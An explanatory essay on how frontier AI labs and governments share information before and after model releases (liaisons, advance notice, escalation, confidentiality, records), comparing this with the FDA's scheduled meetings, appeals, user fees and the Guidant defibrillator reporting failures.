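# Routine communication channels between frontier AI labs and governments

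## What a routine channel between a lab and a government consists of

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their newest models can find security holes in widely used software, and governments want to know about such abilities before attackers can use them. Labs and governments are therefore now in contact before and after major releases, but much of this contact is improvised. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a former White House adviser's description of the American version as "opaque and essentially lawless", with officials getting access through back channels on terms that change from case to case.

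A routine channel is a set of arrangements that a lab and a government settle beforehand. The arrangements have to specify who calls whom when the lab is about to release a model with dangerous capabilities, how early they call, and what happens if the two sides disagree.

The labs' public promises mostly leave open what a routine channel consists of. One of the voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023, reproduced in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on dangerous capabilities and other risks. Google DeepMind's safety framework is a little more specific: if a model reaches a capability level that poses a serious, unaddressed risk to the public, the company will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities".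 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this half marks because of words like "may" and "aim to". That score seems about right, since the framework's sentence doesn't specify which authority would receive the information, through whom, or by when.

### The five parts

A channel that could answer the question needs liaisons, advance notice, an escalation path, confidentiality terms and a written record.

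A liaison is a named person, with a named deputy, through whom an organisation sends and receives official messages. For example, a member of the lab's safety staff and an official at a government testing institute hold each other's direct numbers, and each has a deputy who covers nights and holidays. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for emergencies, with designated contacts at both ends and 24-hour phone lines like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps for incident reports. A deputy also preserves the contact when the liaison leaves, and people in these jobs come and go quickly. Collin Burns lost the directorship of the US testing institute four days after starting, when White House officials raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject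 to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By June 2026, Axios reported, one of the two main architects of the administration's AI policy had stepped back from daily work and the other was preparing to leave.

Advance notice means that a lab tells a government, a stated time ahead, that it will release a model or widen access to it. For example, a lab writes on 1 March that it plans a release on 31 March. The length of notice is disputed, because a lab that waits may release later than a rival that doesn't. The May 2026 draft of Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of models with strong cyber capabilities, allowed the US government up to 90 days with a model. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, some in industry pushed for 14 days, and the signed order has 30. Frazier and Rozenshtein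 thought the benefits of even the 90-day version outweighed its drawbacks, but they also cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that six models once came out within three months. At that rate, a 90-day window would leave testers with about six models to review at any one time.

After a model is released, reporting deadlines are best measured in hours. The incident-regime proposal would require a lab to tell the government about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and keep sending updates as the incident unfolds.

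An escalation path is the agreed order in which a dispute or emergency moves to more senior people, with a time limit at each step. For example, if the two liaisons cannot agree within a day whether a newly found flaw should delay a launch, the question goes to the lab's head of safety and the institute's director, and a day later to the chief executive and a minister. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a precedent called CRITIC, a system dating from 1959 that carries urgent national security warnings from US agencies to top officials, including the President. The most detailed account of how it works is from 1979, when any government official could write a CRITIC cable but only the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, could transmit it to its final destination. A similar split seems sensible for AI, since many people may need to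 raise an alarm and a single office can keep the channel free for urgent messages.

CRITIC carries warnings but does not settle arguments, which is the harder job. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe how Washington settled one in May 2026. On the morning President Trump was due to sign the draft order, his former AI adviser David Sacks phoned him with objections. The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already in flight.

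Confidentiality terms set how a government may use what it learns from a lab, including who may see the information and whether one agency may share it with another. For example, a lab might lend testers an unreleased model on condition that only named staff use it and that the results stay inside the institute. SecureWorld notes that labs sometimes provide versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can look for national security risks. Such a copy would be valuable to a thief. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract attackers.

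A written record is a dated note, seen by both sides, of what each told the other and what they decided. For example, the liaisons exchange half a page of notes after every call and correct it by the following evening. This takes little time but is easy to skip, and the record matters most in a dispute. WIRED's *The White House Is Making Up Its Rules for AI in Real Time* (2026) reported that when a US order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline in June 2026, a person close to the company said it had broken no concrete rule or procedure, while the White House called its behaviour reckless. Agreed notes would have shown what officials knew about the rollout and when they knew it, though they would not have settled what counts as reckless.

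### Who sits at each end

Three groups usually handle communication on the lab's side. Policy staff manage relations with ministers, legislators and their aides, and they tend to be the people an official already knows. Safety staff test the models and know best what a new one can do. Security staff guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and watch for break-ins and misuse. These groups do not automatically share information, so if an official calls the policy team about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), the team will probably have to ask one of the other groups.

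The government's side is more crowded, and the bodies there want different things from the same lab.

Testing institutes want early access to models and enough time to test them. The main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Cyber defence agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, want hospitals, banks and utilities to get new tools quickly so that they can fix their own vulnerabilities before attackers find them. The labs agree, according to company sources in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Intelligence agencies are interested in attack as well as defence, and prefer to keep what they learn secret. Trade departments control exports, so they care about which foreigners can use a model, though they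 also want American products to sell abroad. Police forces want the names and account records of particular users, and may want the lab to keep quiet while they investigate.

Government agencies sometimes want conflicting things from a lab. A cyber defence agency may press for wider access to a model while an export office wants access narrowed. An agreement with one agency also does not bind the others. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research, but the number of contacts has since grown. In July 2026, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group,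 White House Says* (2026).

A federal task force that Trump named the Super Intelligence Force was formed in October. The director of national intelligence leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task Force* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the system for notifying them had not yet been built. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Pentagon official, Emil Michael, would build one for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A lab that found a bad jailbreak that week could reasonably have called CAISI, the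 NSA, the July group or Michael's office, with no obvious way to tell which call would count as notification.

### A channel is not a licence

A channel is a way to share information. Unlike a licensing requirement, it does not let the government refuse a release or make the lab wait for approval. A lab that gives notice through a channel may still release its model on the planned day, even if officials object.

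On paper, the United States has chosen a voluntary channel over licensing. Section 3(c) of the order, reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put the two Anthropic models under export controls, which critics in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) regarded as licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the whole programme "voluntary" in name only. Its best evidence is that, two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive,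 Sam Altman, publicly called this bad news.

The Center is a critic of the administration, but it has a point about the practical effect. It is hard for a lab to decline a request from an official who has just shut down a competitor's product.

A lab seems to have more reason to use the channel than to avoid it, at least if its models already have Washington's attention. Sacks reportedly raised the worry, common in parts of the industry, that voluntary review could turn into licensing, and a lab that reports a weakness does give officials a reason to act. But the June controls rested on export powers that the government holds whether or not labs talk to it. If a lab stays silent, officials may first hear of a problem from a rival company or a newspaper, and decide with less information.

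One concrete reason for the worry is that CAISI sits in the Commerce Department alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Commerce's 2025 statement lists that bureau among those with which CAISI will regularly collaborate. A lab therefore cannot assume that what it tells the testers will be kept from the people who can stop a release. A lab that wants that separation has to get it written into the confidentiality terms.

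An ordinary licensing regime also gives the applicant some protection, such as published standards, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, none of which comes with an informal refusal. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished in mid-October. The executive order creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

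### The reporting rule of 2023 and what followed

A government can also compel a lab to report without claiming any power to refuse. The United States adopted a rule of this kind in 2023. President Biden's executive order of 30 October that year relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Under section 4.2, in the text on GovInfo, the Commerce Secretary had to require companies developing the largest models to report on three matters "on an ongoing basis":

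- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Until NIST issued testing guidance, companies also had to report anything their own red teams had found on a list of subjects, including biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not let Commerce block a release.

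The administration began to apply the rule in January 2024. Its AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests, so officials would have struggled to compare labs' results. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before anyone could learn much from the rule.

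The testing institutes outlasted the 2023 rule. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025, complaining about regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI continued testing, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with labs, including some of unreleased models (Fortune, 2026). In one respect this is better than the 2023 rule, because government staff now test the models themselves, while the rule asked for the companies' own results. But they test only what the labs choose to submit, and CAISI still has no permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld points out.

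Compulsory reporting has returned in some states. California's law, for instance, requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

### Why drugs and devices are a useful comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices and monitors them after sale, has decades more experience with routine channels than AI labs and governments do. It holds scheduled meetings with sponsors, the companies responsible for a drug's trials and application, and keeps minutes. Its relationship with sponsors resembles the one between governments and AI labs. A sponsor knows far more about its product than any official does and has a great deal of money at stake in the launch date. Some harms appear only after many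 people have used the product, so the FDA and the sponsor have to keep talking after approval. Some companies have reported faults late, and some FDA officials have worked too closely with a sponsor. These failures may be more useful to AI labs and governments than the FDA's successes.

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that the administration was considering a process similar to the FDA's drug testing. A day later senior aides played down the idea of mandatory tests, Attack of the Fanboy reported.

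The main difference between the FDA's dealings with drug sponsors and governments' dealings with labs is that the FDA can refuse approval, without which a sponsor cannot lawfully market its drug. Sponsors come to meetings prepared and put up with requests for another trial because the agency will later rule on their application. Most contact between labs and governments is voluntary, and a lab that misses a date with CAISI faces no formal penalty. Labs have softer reasons to cooperate. Axios' company sources mentioned the wish to avoid "more draconian steps", and SecureWorld adds the commercial value of being seen to cooperate. These reasons can weaken when a rival is about to launch. An FDA procedure that works because the agency controls approval may therefore do very little for officials who can only make phone calls that a lab is free to ignore.

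## How drug companies schedule their contact with the FDA

A company developing a new drug deals with the FDA for years before the agency decides whether to approve the drug. They schedule most of their important conversations, and each side knows roughly when a meeting will happen, what the company has to send beforehand and who will write up the result.

The FDA describes the system in two guidance documents, neither of which is legally binding. *Best Practices for Communication Between IND Sponsors and FDA During Drug Development* (FDA, 2017) covers everyday contact by phone, email and letter. The FDA (2026) issued its current guidance on formal meetings in August 2026. RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that this guidance replaced a draft from September 2023. The deadlines carry more weight than the rest of the guidance because the FDA agreed to them with the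 drug industry in exchange for fees and must tell Congress every year how many it met.

### From first human trial to approval

A company that has tested a new heart drug only in animals must file an investigational new drug application (IND) before giving the drug to people. Before filing, it can request a pre-IND meeting to ask, for example, whether its animal studies are sufficient and whether the design of its first human trial looks safe. The meeting can help the company avoid a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing. If the drug works in a way that no existing guidance covers, the company can request an even earlier conversation, which the FDA calls an INTERACT meeting.

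Phase 1 trials mainly test a drug's safety and dose in a small number of people. The FDA encourages a meeting at the end of this phase only for drugs against life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases, because it doesn't have the staff to offer one to every company. Phase 2 trials give a first indication of whether the drug works.

The end-of-phase-2 meeting is probably the most valuable one for the company. Phase 3 trials are large and expensive, and a company that measures the wrong outcome or picks the wrong dose may have to run them again. So the company brings its phase 3 plan and asks the FDA whether good results would support approval.

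After phase 3, the company and the FDA hold a pre-NDA meeting about the new drug application (NDA), the request to sell the drug. They agree on what a complete application must contain and whether any minor parts may arrive late. Once the company applies, the FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For a wholly new drug, it aims to decide on approval within the next ten months, or six if the drug has priority. If the FDA expects to require further studies after approval, it tries to tell the company six to eight weeks before the decision is due.

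The decision is either an approval or a complete response letter, which lists what is wrong with the application. A company that receives the letter can ask for another meeting to discuss what to do next.

Nearly all of these meetings come just before a step that would be costly to undo. They are optional and the company has to request them, but the FDA strongly encourages it to attend the main ones.

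### The six types of meeting

The FDA sorts formal meetings into six types, each with its own timetable. All the figures in the table are calendar days.

| Type | What it is for | FDA answers the request within | Meeting takes place within | Company's briefing package is due | FDA's preliminary answers are due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A stalled programme, a dispute or an important safety issue | 14 days | 30 days of the request | With the request | 2 days before |
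| B | Routine milestones, such as pre-IND and pre-NDA | 21 days | 60 days | 30 days before | 2 days before |
| B (end of phase) | The end of phase 2, and sometimes of phase 1 | 14 days | 70 days | 50 days before | 5 days before |
| C | Anything the other types don't cover | 21 days | 75 days | 47 days before | 5 days before |
| D | One or two narrow questions | 14 days | 50 days | With the request | 5 days before |
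| INTERACT | Novel products, before the pre-IND stage | 21 days | 75 days | With the request | 5 days before |

Type D and INTERACT meetings are recent additions, and the demand for Type D suggests that companies had many small questions for which the older types were poorly suited. Companies requested 390 Type D meetings in the year to September 2023, the first year they were offered, and 873 two years later, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year. To keep these meetings small, the FDA limits them to two topics and to questions that require input from no more than three of its disciplines or divisions. It also asks companies not to split one large meeting into several Type D requests.

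Even a Type A meeting, the urgent kind, can take place as late as 30 days after a company requests it. That wait is tolerable in drug development, where a trial lasts months or years and companies report dangerous side effects to the FDA in separate safety reports with their own deadlines. It would be much too slow for a frontier lab, because Executive Order 14409 gives the US government only 30 days with a model before release.

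### One meeting, step by step

Say the heart drug's maker asks for an end-of-phase-2 meeting on 1 March, and that both sides use all the time they have.

A company's meeting request has to include a proposed agenda, the names of the people the company will bring, and the FDA staff it wants to see. Asking for staff who aren't needed can delay the meeting. The request should also list the company's exact questions, grouped by scientific discipline. The FDA recommends no more than ten, including sub-questions.

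The FDA replies in writing by 15 March. It may refuse the request if the company is not ready, for instance if the briefing package won't include the summary results of phase 2. It must give reasons for a refusal, and a missing minor item is not enough to justify one.

The briefing package is due on 21 March. It contains the final questions, a short history of the drug and of earlier dealings with the FDA, and summaries of the data behind each question. The FDA wants actual numbers, not just a statement that a result was significant, so that reviewers can find problems the company may have missed. If the plan departs from published guidance, the company should say so and explain why.

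FDA staff then meet among themselves to settle their answers, and by 5 May they send the company a preliminary written version. The company has three days to say whether it still wants to meet and, if so, which questions it considers closed. If the answers are clear enough, the two sides sometimes cancel the meeting, and the preliminary answers become the official record. Companies can also ask for written answers from the start, and for some types of meeting the FDA can choose to answer in writing even if the company asked for a conversation. About half of what the FDA counts as formal meetings now consist of written answers alone.

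The meeting takes place on 10 May. An FDA official chairs it, and nobody may record it. The company rarely needs to give a presentation because everyone should have read the package. If the company brings new data, the FDA may not comment on them. The FDA usually asks the company to summarise what the two sides agreed, either after each question or at the end. This is an easy way to discover misunderstandings before the meeting ends.

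The FDA sends its official minutes by 9 June. They list agreements, disagreements and tasks in bullet points. The FDA may add advice it didn't give at the meeting, but it must label it as an addition. The company then has 20 days to send questions about anything unclear, and the FDA has another 20 to answer. If both use their full time, the exchange ends on 19 July, more than four and a half months after the request.

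A company that thinks the minutes of a meeting are wrong first contacts the FDA's project manager. If that doesn't settle the matter, the company adds a written description of the disagreement to its application. The review division then considers the complaint, together with the office director if the director attended the meeting. They either let the minutes stand or issue an addendum, which also notes any objections the company still has.

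The FDA decides what its minutes say, but the company's written version goes into the file whether or not the FDA agrees with it, so anyone who later examines a dispute can read both. The same arrangement would probably suit AI labs and governments if the minutes were due within hours or days instead of 30 days. Under a 30-day deadline, a lab that gave a month's notice of a release and met officials the next day would receive the minutes at about the time of the launch.

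### The two liaisons

Between meetings, contact runs through one person on each side. The FDA's liaison is the regulatory project manager of the division reviewing the drug. The company's liaison is usually the person who leads regulatory affairs for that drug, who assembles the company's submissions and tracks the FDA's requests. An outside consultant can speak for a company only if the company has authorised this in writing.

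Companies sometimes want to go straight to the reviewers, the scientists who assess their data, because it would be quicker. The FDA strongly discourages this. A reviewer who takes such a call may have to interrupt other work, and may give a personal opinion that colleagues and supervisors haven't checked. The advice may also go unrecorded. In rare cases a supervisor allows direct contact on a limited issue, and the reviewer must then write a memo about the conversation and send a copy to the project manager. One complaint about the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm was that contact of this kind went unrecorded.

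Passing everything through one person can create a bottleneck. The FDA reduces this risk by making the project manager a co-leader of the review team. The project manager knows the drug's history and which expert should answer each question, and so can do more than forward messages.

The FDA recommends that the two liaisons settle early how they will communicate, including whether they prefer email or phone, how quickly each should reply and who stands in when one is away. Project managers try to acknowledge a question within three business days, even if only to say when an answer will come. After a phone call about anything complex, the caller follows up in writing. Confidential material goes by secure email.

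If an answer is late, the company asks the project manager for an update, then the project manager's supervisor, then the managers of the division or office. If none of them responds, it can turn to a communications team in the FDA's drug centre or an ombudsman in its biologics centre. Disagreements follow a different escalation path.

One small FDA practice worth copying is that staff are supposed to use words like "must" and "required" only for legal requirements, and words like "should" and "recommend" for advice. What the FDA tells a company about a planned trial is only advice unless it comes with a clinical hold. Companies usually have good reason to follow the advice, but they know whether they have to. When an official calls an AI lab and asks it to narrow a launch, as happened to OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6, the lab may have no comparable way of knowing whether it must comply.

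### Appeals

Under FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), a company that wants to appeal an FDA decision must first ask the division that made it to reconsider. If the division refuses, the appeal goes to the next level of management, normally the office above the division. A company that loses there can file a new appeal one level higher, and so on up to the director of the centre. In the FDA's biologics centre, which handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies, appeals may be decided by anyone from a deputy office director to the centre's director, according to FDA's *SOPP 8005*. After the centre's director has ruled, the company can ask the Commissioner, the head of the FDA, to review the decision, but the Commissioner can decline.

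At each level the official should respond within 30 days, a limit that also appears on the drug centre's web page, FDA's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*. Instead of making a final decision, the official can respond by asking for clarification or calling a meeting, which starts another 30 days after the clarification arrives or the meeting ends. A company that requests a meeting itself may wait a month for it and another month for the ruling. The company can also ask for a panel of outside experts to review a scientific dispute, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the panel's advice.

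The FDA limits appeals in two further ways. First, a company can't include new evidence, or even a new analysis of old data, because the official who made the original decision might have decided differently after seeing it. The company has to take new material back to the division. Second, a company can appeal only regulatory actions, such as a clinical hold or a complete response letter. It can't appeal advice in meeting minutes, because it was never bound to follow that advice.

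Companies rarely use the appeal procedure. The FDA counted 16 appeal responses in the year to September 2024 and seven in the following year, when companies made more than 5,000 meeting requests. Perhaps the meetings settle most disputes, or companies may not want to appeal to the superiors of officials whose goodwill they will need again. We can't tell which from these counts.

Even a crude version of this appeals process would help an AI lab, but the lab could only appeal a decision, and an informal request may not count as one.

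### Do early meetings help?

The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that the FDA's system encourages early and frequent contact, which tends to produce better applications and fewer late surprises. This is plausible because a company that learns before phase 3 that it has picked the wrong outcome to measure can still change it.

It's hard to tell from the FDA's published figures whether early meetings work, because the FDA doesn't report separate approval rates for companies that had them and companies that didn't. Its performance report gives the overall first-cycle approval rate, which is the share of applications approved without the company having to fix and resubmit them. For applications filed in the year to September 2024, the preliminary rate was 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones. The rate for standard applications was 50% four years earlier.

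If early meetings improved applications, the companies that had them would probably do better, but part of the gap could come from which companies get meetings. Experienced companies are more likely both to ask for meetings and to run good trials. The FDA turns down requests that come before the data are ready, so badly run programmes may never get an end-of-phase-2 meeting. Some companies will learn at that meeting that their drug has little chance and drop it. That would be a real benefit of the meeting, but it would raise the approval rate among the remaining applications without improving any of them.

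Early contact could also look less useful than it is. The FDA offers more meetings to makers of drugs with breakthrough status, a label for promising treatments of serious diseases, and some of these drugs are difficult to assess. A fair test would compare similar drugs whose makers got or missed a meeting for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a shortage of FDA staff.

The fee agreements also pay for outside evaluations. For a recent one, the FDA hired Eastern Research Group, a consultancy, to examine the questions that reviewers send companies about manufacturing quality. Each question is supposed to state what the company provided, what is wrong with it, what the FDA needs and why. The FDA published the report in 2025 and invited public comment. This format seems easy for government AI testers to borrow, and a lab is likely to give a better answer to a question that follows it than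 to a request for "more information about safeguards."

### What stays private

Most of this contact is private and happens while a drug is in development. Companies would share less if competitors could read their data. Privacy also helps the FDA learn, because it sees confidential results from many companies working on the same disease. It can use that experience to advise one company as long as it doesn't reveal another's secrets.

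For a long time the FDA did not normally publish its complete response letters, which tell companies that their applications have not been approved, so investors, doctors and patients had to rely on the company's account. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (*BMJ*, 2015), Lurie and colleagues checked 61 such letters against the companies' press releases. The companies had issued no press release for 11 of the letters. Overall, the press releases included only 14% of the points the FDA had made. Seven letters reported higher death rates among people who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

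The study doesn't show that the companies lied. Press releases are short, and many of the FDA's points were technical. But a higher death rate hardly seems like a technical point, and because of the omissions, other companies working on similar drugs could repeat a mistake the FDA had already found.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, all for drugs that it had since approved. In September it added 89 more, including letters about products it had not approved, and said it would release new ones soon after sending them, with trade secrets removed. The FDA can thus keep the discussions that lead to a decision private while publishing its reasons, and labs and governments could do the same.

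### Who pays for the meetings

The FDA can hold thousands of meetings a year largely because drug companies pay for them. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that support the review of their products, and the FDA commits to deadlines. Every five years, the agency renegotiates the terms with the industry and consults patient and consumer groups, and Congress has to renew the law.

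According to FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page, the current law expires in September 2027, and the FDA can't keep collecting the fees without a new one. The agency published its proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). RAPS reported that the deadlines for reviewing applications would stay the same. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, wants Congress to renew the programme on time.

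Critics object that the fees buy influence. An agency that needs the industry's money, and has to agree its targets with the industry every five years, may become reluctant to disappoint it. The usual reply is that companies pay for a timely decision, not a favourable one. This reply has some merit, because the FDA meets its target by deciding on time, whether it approves or rejects the drug.

The reply is weaker against a subtler version of the objection, that the deadlines shape how the FDA spends its time. The targets leave out important work, including monitoring drugs after approval, and staff who are short of time will probably put the work that is reported to Congress first. Deadlines also risk rushing decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems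 later, though the FDA disputed the data. A government institute that took money from labs to test their models quickly would raise the same concerns.

The fees did not protect the FDA from the government's 2025 staff cuts. The agency lost experienced people to layoffs and departures, and a hiring pause kept it from advertising jobs to outsiders. It hired 17 of the 44 people it had promised to hire that year under the fee agreement. It also postponed a public workshop on drug manufacturing because the planned speakers and policy staff had been laid off or had left.

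The FDA told Congress that its performance on meetings nevertheless improved, but its figures only partly support this. The table shows the share of meetings and written answers that met their deadlines. The 2025 figures are preliminary, and both years end in September.

| Type | Meetings on time, 2024 | Meetings on time, 2025 | Written answers on time, 2024 | Written answers on time, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
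| A | 79% | 79% | 60% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 83% | 89% | 85% |
| B (end of phase) | 83% | 91% | 100% | 91% |
| C | 87% | 87% | 90% | 88% |
| D | 88% | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| INTERACT | 97% | 84% | 97% | 91% |

Three types of meeting became more punctual and only INTERACT meetings became less so, even though the FDA scheduled at least 100 more meetings than the year before. Written answers became less punctual for four of the six types. The jump for Type A means little because there were only ten such answers in each year. Staff may have prioritized the meetings, where a company is waiting on a fixed day, and let the written work run late.

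Urgent (Type A) meetings were late most often in both years. About one in five missed the 30-day limit, probably because the FDA has to fit them into calendars that are already full. A testing institute that wants to respond quickly to emergencies may need to keep some staff time free.

The percentages also don't measure the quality of the answers. A new project manager can send the minutes on time without knowing what a predecessor promised the company two years earlier. When experienced staff leave, the written record may be the only evidence of that promise.

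## Faults reported late, in the cases of Guidant's defibrillators and Zolgensma

A company can schedule a meeting about a trial it is planning, but it can't predict when it will discover a fault. For products already on sale, the FDA therefore relies on reporting deadlines that start when something goes wrong. Medical devices have had such deadlines for decades. Even so, when Guidant, an American maker of heart devices, found in 2002 that one of its defibrillators could short-circuit, it left doctors unaware of the fault until 2005.

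### The deadlines for device makers

Device makers have three main deadlines for reporting problems to the FDA.

| What the company reports | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | The company learns of information that "reasonably suggests" one | 30 calendar days |
| An urgent hazard | The company learns of a reportable event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or of one on which the FDA has requested reports in writing | 5 working days |
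| A correction or removal | The company starts to fix or withdraw a device to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days |

The first deadline comes from eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the second from FindLaw's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*, and the third from eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR Part 803*), a manufacturer has 30 days to report an event from the day any of its employees becomes aware of it. If a hospital tells a Guidant technician on 1 March that a defibrillator failed to fire, the report is due by 31 March, even if the technician never tells head office. A malfunction that hurt nobody must still be reported if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The company doesn't need proof, because the information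 can be an observation or a professional opinion.

The rules also make it easier to report before the facts are complete. A company that learns more later files a supplementary report. According to the trade publication MD+DI, reporting an event or a correction does not count as admitting that the device caused harm.

Under a separate rule, the maker of a high-risk device needs the FDA's approval before it makes a design change that affects safety or effectiveness. It can make other changes without approval and list them in its annual report. The company first decides which kind of change it is making, and Guidant misled the FDA at this step.

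### What Guidant knew

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and gives it a shock if it starts beating chaotically. If the device short-circuits while charging for the shock, the patient can die within minutes.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) is the most reliable account of what Guidant knew, because it lists facts that the company admitted. Guidant discovered in 2002 that its Ventak Prizm 2 DR could short-circuit. It changed the device that April and again on 13 November, when it added an insulating sleeve. In its annual report to the FDA in August 2003, Guidant presented the November change as minor and wrote that "device performance is unaffected by this change". It later admitted that the change affected safety and that the report was false and misleading.

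Guidant also kept selling devices it had made before the fix. *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) found that surgeons implanted about 4,000 of them afterwards, including some 1,300 that Guidant shipped from its own stock. Guidant commissioned this panel of outside experts after the scandal and let them choose whom to interview, but they did not check whether the documents they received were complete.

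A second model, the Contak Renewal, had a similar fault. In July 2004 Guidant learned that a doctor in Spain had seen a warning screen while testing a patient's Renewal. The doctor checked the wires leading to the heart, found nothing wrong and sent the patient home. The patient died about a week later when the device failed. This was the first death Guidant knew of from the Renewal's fault, and the fourth short circuit. On 26 August Guidant stopped shipping the model but continued to market the units already in the field.

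By March 2005 Guidant knew of twelve such failures. That month it sent doctors a "product update" on how to respond to the warning screen. The update didn't mention the fault, the death in Spain or the other failures. Because it changed the instructions to reduce a health risk, it legally counted as a correction, and Guidant had ten working days to report it to the FDA but missed the deadline.

### The death that exposed the fault

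Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a genetic heart disease, died in March 2005 when his Prizm defibrillator short-circuited. Surgeons had implanted it in 2001, before Guidant fixed the flaw. About two weeks before his death, another patient almost died after the same model failed, according to *New Report of Problems at Guidant* (Meier, 2005). The public learned of that case only in July, when the FDA posted Guidant's report in a database.

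Oukrop's doctors learned from Guidant that the model had a history of electrical failures, and they urged the company to warn other doctors. *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) reported that Guidant refused because it did not consider the problem significant. Guidant warned them only in late May, once it knew the problem was about to become public. On 17 June, at the FDA's urging, it recalled about 29,000 defibrillators of the two lines. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

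### What Guidant reported and how it defended its silence

Guidant insisted that it had made all the reports the FDA required, which was partly true. It had told the FDA about the twelve Renewal failures, but in documents unrelated to the March update. An official reading one of these would have learned that a device had failed, but not necessarily that Guidant had found a common cause.

Accounts differ on how much Guidant revealed about its repair of the Renewal. Tim Ulatowski, an FDA official, said in 2005 that Guidant had notified the agency in a filing of manufacturing changes to correct the short circuits. Prosecutors later argued that Guidant had falsely described the changes as a way "to improve process throughout", according to the Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*. They also said the company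 had advised its sales staff to tell doctors "nothing was broken". In both accounts, the FDA understood the extent of the problem only when it reviewed the devices in 2005.

Guidant had a better argument for not alarming patients. The failures were rare, and replacing a defibrillator means another operation, which has its own risks. In February 2005 a competitor, Medtronic, warned doctors about a battery fault that it thought might affect up to 1.5% of one model. About 15% of the patients with that model had it replaced, which is roughly ten operations for every device likely to fail, even on Medtronic's highest estimate.

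But this doesn't explain why Guidant misled the FDA, which could have helped the company decide what to tell patients. Nor does it explain why Guidant kept selling the old stock, since patients who did not yet have a defibrillator could have received a repaired one without extra surgery.

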